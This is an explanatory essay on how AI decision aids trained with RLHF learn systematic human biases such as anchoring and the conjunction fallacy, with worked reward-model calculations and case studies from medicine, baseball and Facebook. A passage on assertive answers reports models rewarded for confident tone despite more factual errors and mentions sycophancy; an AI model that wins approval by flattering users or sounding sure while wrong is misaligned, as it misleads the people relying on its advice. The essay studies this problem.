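# Learning from Biased Human Feedback in AI Decision Aids

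## Decision aids and how they learn from human feedback

A decision aid is a system that advises people on decisions. Examples include a diagnostic assistant for doctors and a general chatbot when someone asks it whether to take a job. Developers usually train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare or rate the system's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Some of the mistakes people make when giving feedback are consistently in the same direction, and an aid can learn to repeat those mistakes.

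Suppose a woman with asthma on her chart comes to a clinic short of breath. Two earlier clinicians attributed her breathlessness to asthma, but she isn't wheezing, and neither steroids nor an inhaler has helped, which suggests another cause, such as heart failure. The physician asks an AI assistant for an opinion and gets two draft answers. One repeats the asthma diagnosis, and the other suggests heart failure and urgent tests. The physician read the chart first and anchored on it, so they think the asthma draft is right and approve it. Their approval is then added to the training data as positive feedback for that draft.

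The assistant here is invented, but the patient closely resembles a real one. *Dyspnea in an Asthmatic Patient Following an Influenza Infection* (Davidoff, 2025) describes a 45-year-old woman whom two clinicians in turn treated for an asthma flare-up after flu. When she saw a third clinician, five weeks after the flu diagnosis, she was taking 32 breaths a minute and could not speak in full sentences, but she had no wheeze and her blood oxygen was normal. That clinician sent her to hospital. Her heart was pumping out less than 20% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat (a healthy heart pumps out more than half), and she is now waiting for a transplant. Davidoff blames "diagnosis momentum", the tendency of each new clinician to accept the previous one's diagnosis.

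If training treats the physician's approval as the target, then the better the assistant fits it, the more reliably it will suggest "asthma" to the next physician who already suspects asthma. To reject the approval, the developers need grounds outside it for calling it wrong, such as a heart scan, a second doctor's opinion, or a guess at what this physician would have said after more thought. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of diagnoses as an example and describes the general problem for decision aids as a "fundamental tension between matching human-provided feedback" and avoiding the systematic biases in it. A scan eventually settles the asthma case, but a lot of advice can't be checked by any comparable test.

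### Advice and orders

User approval is a better test of a system that only carries out orders than of a decision aid. Someone who tells a program to translate a letter or sort a spreadsheet has already decided what they want, so they can judge the result mostly by whether it matches the instruction. People who consult a decision aid haven't decided yet, and may be asking because they don't trust their own first view. Their feedback therefore grades advice on a question they could not settle alone.

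In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which software qualifies. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional and let the professional independently review the basis for them, so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on the software. This arrangement depends on the professional to catch the software's errors, so it protects patients less when the two share an error, as they would if the software had learned it from professionals.

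General chatbots both give advice and carry out tasks. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about a million messages to OpenAI's chatbot. They put 49% under "asking", meaning that the user wants information or clarification to inform a decision, and 40% under "doing", meaning that the user wants a piece of output or a finished task. In the rest, people were expressing themselves. "Asking" probably includes simple lookups, such as a runner checking a marathon's qualifying times, so 49% is likely too high an estimate of the share of messages seeking advice in the ordinary sense. Asking was still the largest category outside work in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied the narrower category of personal guidance,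 searching for it in roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026.

### From feedback to a trained model

Whatever a person chooses, ranks or approves, when asked or observed, is an *expressed preference*. Developers can collect expressed preferences in several forms:

- **Comparisons.** A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one.
- **Ratings.** A person gives a single answer a score, or a thumbs up or down.
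- **Corrections.** A person edits an answer into what it should have been.
- **Observed choices.** Nobody asks for a verdict. The developers record what the person clicks on, how long they read, or which suggestion they follow.

Changing the form of the feedback does not by itself remove the anchored physician's error. The physician would still pick the asthma draft over the other, rate it highly, edit "heart failure" back to "asthma", and order more steroids.

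The best-known way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it relies mainly on comparisons. In outline it goes like this:

1. Developers train a language model on a huge body of text to predict the next word. At this point it can continue a text but isn't much use as an assistant.
2. They often fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are good answers that people have written out by hand.
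3. The model generates several answers to each of many prompts, and human raters say which they prefer.
4. The developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to those judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and the fitting adjusts the numbers until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
5. The language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

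*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives two reasons to use raters rather than just collect more demonstrations. Judging an answer is usually easier, faster and cheaper than writing one, and a comparison also carries information about how two answers differ. The paper likens the first reason to the gap in computer science between solving a problem and checking a solution. The saving is largest at step 5, where the reward model replaces the raters and no person needs to read the answers.

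The reward model also passes on whatever it learned at step 4. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reinforcement learning step and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they have the same weakness. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that both RLHF and DPO depend on people judging outputs accurately. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that training highly capable systems on slightly flawed feedback can amplify the flaws.

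### The standard choice model

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores, which nobody can observe, to choices, which the developers can record. Such a rule is a *choice model*. The standard one, which researchers call Boltzmann-rational, is:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here A and B are the two answers, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward, r(A), is a number that measures how good answer A is by the rater's own standards. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at x = 0 and approaches 100% as x grows and 0% as x falls. The *rationality parameter*, β, determines how reliably people pick the answer with the higher reward.

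If β = 1 and answer A is worth one point more than answer B, the rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If the gap widens to three points, the probability rises to about 95%, which fits the intuition that people seldom get easy comparisons wrong. Raising β has a similar effect. With a one-point gap, the rater picks A about 99% of the time when β = 5, about 52% when β = 0.1, and exactly 50% when β = 0, the same as a coin flip.

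Developers fit a reward model by running this calculation backwards. If raters prefer A to B 73 times in 100, and β is set to 1, the formula implies that A is worth about one point more. Real datasets rarely contain a hundred verdicts on the same pair, so developers fit the model by finding scores for thousands of answers that together make the recorded choices as probable as possible. According to Horter and colleagues, they usually use a single fixed value of β for all raters and comparisons, which assumes that people are as reliable when judging a diagnosis as when judging a poem.

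### Noise and bias

The model allows for only one kind of human error, *noise*, which is random error with no consistent direction. In the example above, noise makes the rater choose wrongly 27 times in 100. A tired rater sometimes clicks A by mistake and sometimes B, and over many judgements these slips average out. A *cognitive bias* is a tendency to err in a predictable direction, so more data of the same sort doesn't average it out.

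Under the formula, as long as β is above zero, physicians choose the answer with the higher reward more than half the time. If heart failure is the better answer by their own standards, noisy physicians will still favour it on the whole, and asking more of them makes the majority clearer. But if 80 out of 100 have read "asthma" on the chart and anchored on it, asking another thousand who have read the same chart only makes the wrong majority steadier. With any positive β, the fitted model can match that majority only by scoring asthma higher than heart failure.

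Raters are prone to both kinds of error. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists boredom, fading attention and lack of time among the causes of bad labels, as well as cognitive biases, common misconceptions and false memories. Some causes produce both kinds of error. Time pressure, for example, leads to random slips and also pushes people towards mental shortcuts, which produce bias. Shah and colleagues name several biases that could affect raters, including a tendency to agree with whatever is put to them, a preference for answers that match their own worldview, and sensitivity to the order in which they see things. A bias can also act on what people learn from experience, before anyone asks them for a judgement. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) models confirmation bias as a permanent filter on what a user takes in,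 so the user reasons correctly from distorted experience and settles on a distorted belief.

Anchoring, the bias in the asthma case, is the excessive influence of an early piece of information on later judgement. In medicine the anchor can be a triage label or another clinician's first impression, as *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) explains. The best large-scale evidence comes from *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), which covered 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Before the doctor arrived, a nurse noted the reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of cases the note mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for clinical differences, doctors tested for a blood clot in the lungs in 8.8% of visits when the note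 mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% when it didn't. Clots were found within 30 days at almost the same rate in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%), so the mention of heart failure seems to have discouraged testing without being a sign of lower risk.

Nurses don't write these notes at random, and Ly and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been responding to how patients described their symptoms. The gap is also much smaller than in the 80-out-of-100 illustration. Still, it runs in one direction across a very large number of decisions, which random errors would not produce.

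The standard example of a bias that clearly misleads most people is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in the early 1980s. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They then say whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second option (about 85% in one well-known version), but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

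The problem converts directly into RLHF data. The prompt is the description and the question, answer A is "bank teller", answer B is "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", and human labellers typically prefer B. Horter and colleagues build their training data from pairs like this, with one correct answer and one that people tend to prefer because of a known bias. A reward model that fits the typical labels will score B higher.

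The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig objected that even here people may reasonably take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make B a sensible answer to a slightly different question. When experimenters asked how many of 100 people fitting Linda's description would be bank tellers, and how many would be feminist bank tellers, the error rate fell to around 20%. But when they kept the original question and changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still got it wrong. Misreading therefore probably explains some of the effect but not all of it, and a developer who marks every choice of B as biased is assuming that the raters understood the question as intended.

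Horter and colleagues openly assume that a rater who picks B also has a *latent preference* for A, which the rater would express without the bias. They try to recover it by giving less weight to judgements that a language model flags as probably biased. Shah and colleagues use a similar standard when they ask for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. In the Linda example, probability theory determines what the latent preference should be, and a heart scan does the same for the breathless patient. Neither helps when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, and researchers dispute whether people in that position have a latent preference to recover.

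## How a good fit to biased feedback produces a wrong reward

The Linda problem has a right answer, so we can calculate exactly how biased labels affect a reward model and an assistant trained on it. Suppose 75% of raters pick answer B (Linda is a feminist bank teller) and 25% pick answer A (she is a bank teller). The error rate on the original question was somewhat higher, but 75% simplifies the arithmetic.

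### The wrong answer gets the higher score

In the standard choice model, only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction. Call it d = r(B) − r(A), so that a positive d means the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. The choice model then predicts that a rater will pick B with probability logistic(βd). If a share p of n raters actually picked B, the logarithm of the probability of all their choices together is:

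n [p ln(logistic(βd)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − logistic(βd))]

Fitting the reward model means finding the d that makes this quantity as large as possible. Its slope is nβ(p − logistic(βd)), which is positive when the model predicts too few choices of B and negative when it predicts too many. The peak is where the predicted share equals the real one, so logistic(βd) = p, and therefore:

d = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p))

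With p = 0.75 and β = 1, d is ln 3, or about 1.10. The best possible fit to these labels scores the wrong answer about 1.10 points higher than the right one.

More data only makes this result more certain. With 100 raters, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. With 10,000 raters it runs from about 1.05 to 1.14, and every value in it still favours the wrong answer.

Lowering β to account for unreliable raters widens the reward gap, because if people respond only weakly to differences in reward, it takes a larger difference to explain the same 75% majority. The wrong answer leads by 11 points at β = 0.1 and by 0.22 at β = 5. No positive β changes the sign of d, which depends only on whether p is above or below one half. A negative β would put A ahead, but a single β applies to the whole dataset, so it would reverse every comparison that the raters got right.

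Noise has a milder effect than bias. Suppose the raters have no bias, A is worth one point more than B by their own standards, and 73% of them pick A when they are paying attention. If they click at random half the time, the share picking A falls to about 62%, and the fitted lead of A shrinks from 1 point to 0.47. The reward model underestimates how much better A is but still ranks it first, because random clicking can only pull the share towards 50%, not past it.

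### Optimisation magnifies the error

A reward model that is wrong by 1.10 points might sound like a modest problem, since a quarter of the raters still chose the right answer. But the assistant doesn't copy the raters' proportions. Reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever scores highest, and usually the only thing holding it back is a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The strength of the penalty is a number, λ. For the most common form of penalty, the best policy (the assistant's probabilities of giving each output) has an exact formula:

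π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives output y, π(y) is the probability after training, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Training therefore multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(d/λ). If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and λ = 0.1, the odds become exp(10 ln 3) = 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. The trained assistant is then wrong about 99.998% of the time, although only 75% of the labels were wrong.

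The same magnification helps when the labels are noisy but not biased. The table gives the share of right answers after training for the biased raters and the distracted ones, with β = 1 and even starting odds.

| Penalty λ | Biased raters (25% of labels right) | Distracted raters (62% of labels right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 99.1% |

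This explains why RLHF can work well with careless raters, and why that success is not evidence that it can cope with biased ones. A good starting model offers little protection against biased feedback. If the model gave the right answer 99% of the time before training, then by the same calculation with λ = 0.1, it would be wrong 99.8% of the time afterward.

These figures describe the optimum of training, and developers often stop before reaching it. A real reward model also uses the same network to score many answers, so labels on other questions can raise or lower the score for this one. Still, Horter and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in models they trained on biased labels. DPO has the same optimum, so the calculation applies to it too.

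### Why held-out feedback hides the problem

Developers usually check a reward model on *held-out* feedback, meaning comparisons kept out of the training data. On the Linda pair, a reward model that scores B higher agrees with 75% of the held-out labels, while one that correctly scores A higher agrees with only 25%. A developer who used this test to choose between them would keep the wrong one. Its probabilities would also look right, because it correctly predicts that 75% of raters will pick B.

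Held-out tests are good at detecting when a flexible model has memorised random errors in its training data, such as one rater's misclick. The held-out data contain different errors, so the model does badly on them. But the tests don't detect a bias that both sets share. If most physicians in the training data anchored on "asthma", so did most of those in the test data, and a model that has learned to anchor will pass the test.

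Asking new people to compare two finished assistants may not expose the error if they share the original raters' bias. To expose it, developers need a test whose answers come from a source other than raters' judgments, such as a heart scan or a proof.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that this failure goes far beyond chatbots. Many algorithms predict people's behaviour when their designers want to learn about a mental state, such as what people prefer or what an expert knows. Kleinberg et al. call this an *inversion problem*, because the designers have to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state behind it. Their opening example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist crisps, so they used to buy only small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that they will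 eat whatever crisps are in the house, so it orders larger and larger bags.

They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew need physics to convert that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, inferring preferences from choices requires a theory of how people choose. The Boltzmann-rational model is one such theory, but it treats all human error as random, and collecting more choices doesn't correct that assumption.

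Whether a project has an inversion problem depends on its goal. If a social media company only wants people to click, predicting clicks is enough. Kleinberg et al. think such cases are rare and say they struggled to come up with any, but their evidence is a collection of examples, some stronger than others.

### Radiologists and knees

Software that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' reports, because developers seldom have a more direct record of what was wrong with the patient. Kleinberg et al. distinguish what a radiologist says about an image from their expert judgement of it, and say fatigue might make the two differ. They write that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, and that as far as they know, developers don't usually record how long the radiologist had been working.

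*Fatigue in radiology*, a review by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), reports mixed evidence. In one experiment, 40 readers looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another, trainees got worse at finding lung nodules by the end of the day (from 79% to 75%), but qualified radiologists didn't. In real practice, ten trainees on long shifts made major errors in 2% of their reports during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A more recent review, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, reports that radiologists' errors peak 10 to 12 hours into a shift, but that studies of evening and night work disagree.

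Even where fatigue reduces accuracy, it may not produce bias. Tired readers may just be making more mistakes in both directions, which would act as noise. A better example of a consistent error is an experiment that Kleinberg et al. also mention, in which researchers superimposed a picture of a gorilla on the last of a set of X-rays. A large share of the radiologists missed it, and a model trained on their reports would learn to miss it too.

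In one study of breast cancer screening, experts' decisions changed in a consistent and helpful direction as they went on working. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers the experts caught stayed the same over 200 consecutive mammograms without a proper break. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th mammogram, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The experts seem to have become more reluctant to call women back without getting worse at telling cancers apart from harmless features. A developer who assumed that fatigue spoils decisions late in a session would be giving less weight to the more accurate labels. However, the study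 covers only time since the last break, so the pattern may be different at the end of a long shift.

Knee pain is a stronger example because researchers had a second source of labels. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale. In a dataset of 4,172 American patients, Black patients reported considerably more knee pain than others did, and differences in the radiologists' grades explained only 9% of the gap. The researchers trained a neural network on the same X-rays to predict the patients' own pain reports instead of the grades. On 1,295 patients held out of training, the network's severity scores explained 43% of the gap. Some of the extra pain evidently had visible causes in the knee that the grades had missed, so it wasn't all due to outside causes such as stress. A network trained to predict the grades could have passed every test on held-out grades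 and still missed those causes.

Patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. When the researchers simulated using the network's scores instead of the grades to decide who might be eligible for a knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The scores are still only a rough guide to any one person's pain, since they explained just 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades.

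Kleinberg et al. present this as clinicians' implicit bias. But the grading scale may be at least partly responsible, since its developers worked with white British patients decades ago, and an unprejudiced radiologist who applied it correctly would miss the same things. Either way, someone training a model gets labels that are wrong in a consistent direction. The cause matters more to someone trying to fix the labels, because training radiologists to avoid prejudice wouldn't repair the scale.

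### The strike zone

Baseball has an unusually clear standard for judging human calls. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a "strike" if it passed through the strike zone, a rectangle over home plate that the rules define, and a "ball" if it didn't. The zone umpires enforce is shorter, wider and roughly oval. Kleinberg et al. imagine a robot umpire trained on human calls, which would learn the oval. In a corner of the rectangle where umpires call three out of four strikes "ball", the calculation for the Linda problem applies unchanged, and training on another million pitches would only make the robot's estimate of the oval more precise.

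The enforced zone also changes with the state of play. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed over a million pitches from 2009 to 2011. When the batter had two strikes, and a third would put them out, the chance of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners. The zone grew when the batter had three balls and needed one more to walk to first base. The Hardball Times' *The Compassionate Umpire* also found that the zone shrank when the batter was in trouble and grew when the pitcher was.

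Umpires may be sparing whoever is about to lose, but they could also be making a sensible guess. A pitcher who has thrown three balls will probably aim for the middle of the zone, so an umpire who got a poor view of the next pitch has some reason to call it a strike. Even if that guess is reasonable for the umpire, it would be a mistake to build it into a machine that can measure where the ball went.

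The major leagues introduced such a machine in 2026. Human umpires still make the calls, and players can challenge them. The machine overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*). Players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong, so umpires' overall error rate is much lower than 54%. The machine avoids the inversion problem because it compares the ball's measured position with a defined zone, without learning from umpires.

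### News Feed and People You May Know

Kleinberg et al. rely most heavily on *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), a study of Facebook that two of the four, Ludwig and Mullainathan, also co-wrote. It starts from the psychological finding that people tend to favour their own group more when they choose quickly than when they think first. If so, an algorithm trained on quick choices should be more biased than one trained on careful choices. Facebook has both kinds of algorithm. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through without much thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, and in a survey of 300 users, people said they considered those decisions more carefully.

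The researchers asked 662 American users to share their screens and rate, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each friend's post near the top of their News Feed. Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, those by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. For 436 of the users, the researchers also checked People You May Know, where they detected no difference and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and News Feed again favoured the user's own group, by 1.11 places. The Indian sample was too small to rule out a moderate bias in People You May Know.

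The comparison fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people choose, and nobody outside Facebook knows exactly how they work. The questions also differed. For suggested friends, the researchers asked how familiar the person was, not whether the user wanted to add them. Users might also have hidden a preference for their own race out of politeness, although none of the 50 users the researchers asked had guessed the study was about race.

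To test the role of speed, Agan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 981 people each chose four films from a list of 42. The researchers randomly assigned each film a stranger's name as its recommender, so the names gave no information about the films. People with five minutes and a fast countdown clock were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For people with 15 minutes, the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first moved own-group recommendations up by 2.7 places, and the second by about one place.

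A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less clear result. The men's preference for their own group was under one percentage point in both conditions and statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet the algorithms trained on their choices still ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher (rushed) and 1.9 places higher (unhurried). Sorting can produce such gaps because it depends only on which prediction is larger, however small the difference. If an algorithm predicts that people will choose one film 18.0% of the time and another 17.8% of the time, it always ranks the first above the second. This is the extreme case of the magnification calculated earlier, with λ close to zero. Sorting magnifies chance differences as well as biases, so chance may account for part of the result.

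People then choose from the ranking, which can add more bias. Agan and colleagues compared three sets of ten posts for a smaller group of 104 Facebook users. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. If the next round of training includes reactions like these, the algorithm will learn from choices that its own earlier ranking helped to skew.

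### Assertive answers

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues extend the argument to large language models, which also learn from biased human behaviour. They doubt that more data will solve the problem. An early experiment on chatbots shows how the problem can arise in the kind of feedback developers use for RLHF.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several language models to answer either assertively or hesitantly. They hid this instruction from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for errors, and checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers flagged factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the hesitant ones, while the researchers found them in 24.6% and 12.5% respectively. The crowdworkers therefore missed most of the errors in the assertive answers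 and rated the less accurate style as the more accurate one, even though they had been instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

A reward model fitted to those error reports would favour assertive answers as more accurate, even though the researchers' checks found more errors in them. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and a user might reasonably prefer a fuller answer with more mistakes. That would justify rating the assertive answers as more useful, but the crowdworkers rated them as more accurate. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks may also have been imperfect.

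Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This can't show that a confident tone caused the high ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, with models trained in other ways. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 was more assertive, as it would be if RLHF had rewarded tone as well as substance. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other respects. An assistant can also win approval by agreeing with its user. Researchers have studied this behavior, called sycophancy, far more closely than assertiveness.

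## What a true preference hidden by bias could be, and whether people have one

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job for a riskier one. The chatbot drafts a case for staying and a case for leaving, and the person approves the case for staying. A developer who suspects that an exaggerated fear of loss influenced this choice might think the person really prefers to leave. The developer can't observe that preference directly. The claim is that the person would choose to leave under other conditions, and its meaning depends on what those conditions are.

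Welfare economists have argued about those conditions for about twenty years. They traditionally judge whether people are better off by whether they get what they choose, but psychologists have shown that choices change with details that seem irrelevant. Many behavioural economists respond by treating such choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this project *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They think the project rests on a false picture of the mind.

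### Four definitions of a latent preference

The most modest definition of a true preference is the choice a person would make, given their existing aims, if they had their facts and logic right. If the person in the example is staying only because they misread the new offer and think it pays less, correcting the mistake would reveal a preference for leaving. Infante and colleagues accept that some real cases are this simple. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest one. Presumably they would all rather pay less for the same electricity.

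The economist Douglas Bernheim has a more careful definition of a mistaken choice, which Thoma (2020) discusses in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. He counts a choice as a mistake if it rests on an understanding of the options that conflicts with information available to the person, and if they would otherwise have chosen something else. Applying this definition requires a fact or a rule of logic to check the person's understanding against. If the person understands everything and still finds the choice hard, the definition doesn't help.

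A more ambitious definition of a true preference is the choice a person would make after ideal deliberation. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Nobody meets these conditions, so anyone who uses this definition has to predict what people would choose if they did.

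Bernheim and Antonio Rangel rely on stability instead. They first discard choices that a person made when unable to process the information properly. Among the remaining choices, they count one option as better for the person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If the person's choice still varies, they don't rank the two options. This approach requires watching the same person choose in many settings and deciding which differences between settings are irrelevant.

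The fourth candidate is *reflective equilibrium*, a term from the philosopher John Rawls's work on moral judgement. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to everyday decisions, where it means the choice a person would make after thinking carefully about everything they could have known when deciding. This is less demanding than complete information, because a decision doesn't become a mistake when later events turn out badly or the person's tastes change. An algorithm can replace much of the person's own reflection, provided they end up with the choice that careful thought would have led to.

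### The error in a decision

Ludwig and colleagues write the gap between actual and ideal decisions as:

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Here D(X) is the decision the person makes, D*(X) is the one they would make in reflective equilibrium, and X stands for their circumstances and personal tastes. The subtraction makes literal sense when the decision is a number, such as the percentage of pay to put into a pension. For a choice between two chatbot answers, ε indicates whether the person picked the wrong one.

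Approaches to helping people differ in what they assume about ε. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices, known as *revealed preference*, assume ε is zero or too small to justify interfering. Nudge designers assume it has the same sign for everyone, or at least that its average is large and in a known direction. A traditional recommender system suggests what similar people have chosen, which works if ε averages to zero among people with similar characteristics. The standard choice model in RLHF makes nearly the same assumption by treating all error as noise.

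Suppose three workers each save 4% of their pay. Ana and Ben would save more if they thought it through, but Carla is close to eviction and needs the money now. The table shows the effect of a nudge that moves all three to 8%.

| Worker | Saves now | Would save in reflective equilibrium | ε now | ε after the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4% | 12% | −8 | −4 |
| Ben | 4% | 8% | −4 | 0 |
| Carla | 4% | 0% | +4 | +8 |

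The nudge halves Ana's error and removes Ben's, but it doubles Carla's. A recommender that learned from these three workers would suggest 4%, which is wrong for all of them.

Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms that find a different D* for each person. They take as their model Save More Tomorrow, an American programme in which workers discussed their savings with an adviser. In its first trial, 28% of those who met the adviser raised their savings at once, 56% agreed to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. These different choices fit the idea that the right answer varies between people, but they don't show that the workers had reached reflective equilibrium. The adviser capped the suggested increase at 5% for workers who seemed unwilling to save more than that, so some of their answers may reflect his suggestion.

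### Whether a stable choice can be mistaken

Ludwig and colleagues propose a stability test to find out whether an algorithm is bringing people closer to reflective equilibrium. Developers would show a small random sample of users extra information, or the same decision in a new framing. If a user's decision doesn't change, the developers might assume it is the one the user would make in reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect and expect that better ones exist.

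A stable choice can be mistaken. Someone who wrongly believes that a tariff is the cheapest will choose it in every layout of the price list. Many people still got the Linda problem wrong after the experimenters reworded it to prevent misreading. The anchored physician might stick to "asthma" through every rearrangement of the same chart and change their mind only after seeing a heart scan. So the test exposes a factual mistake only if the developers happen to include the fact that would correct it. Bernheim's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't require a mistaken choice to be unstable.

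A choice can also be unstable without being mistaken. Someone torn between two flats may change their mind daily even if neither flat is the wrong choice. If a skilled salesperson talks someone out of a decision they had thought about for months, the change doesn't show that the original decision was poor. The test measures how firmly people hold their decisions, which depends on stubbornness as well as careful thought.

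Ludwig and colleagues also suggest using what psychologists already know about particular biases. For example, after a long run of patients with the same diagnosis, a doctor may fall for the gambler's fallacy and feel that a different one is due. The doctor's judgement after seeing patients with a mix of diagnoses is probably closer to reflective equilibrium. This method doesn't assume that firmly held judgements are correct, but it works only for biases that researchers understand well.

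### Where removing the bias leaves one answer

In the Linda problem, the definitions based on correct logic, ideal deliberation and full reflection all imply that a person who understood the question and wanted to answer it correctly would choose "bank teller". The stability definition is less helpful, because people's answers change with the wording and some people are wrong in every version.

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. Ludwig and colleagues describe an experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer in which students imagined that their company was 90% of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect. A competitor had just built a better and cheaper one. Of these students, 85% said they would spend the last 10% of the budget. When the researchers asked about spending $1 million on the plane without mentioning any earlier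 spending, most students said no.

Ludwig and colleagues treat the mismatch as evidence that the first answer is an error, but we can't tell from the mismatch alone which answer is wrong. We also need the sunk-cost argument that the money already spent is gone whatever the company does, so it gives the company no reason to finish an inferior plane. If the students wanted the company to make money, as the scenario suggests, removing the bias leaves them with one preference, to stop.

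People's aims are often less clear than that. A student who no longer enjoys their four-year degree might say, "I've already put in three years." This could be the sunk-cost fallacy, or the student could mean that the degree is now only a year away, which is a good reason to continue. The student may also want to be someone who finishes what they start, in which case continuing isn't a mistake by their own standards. A developer who labels every such remark as bias would be treating some people's values as errors to correct.

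### Where several answers remain, or none

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing experiment, from 1981, participants considered a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The options are the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group took the certain option and 78% of the second group took the gamble. If the groups were similar, at least half the participants would have chosen differently in the other version.

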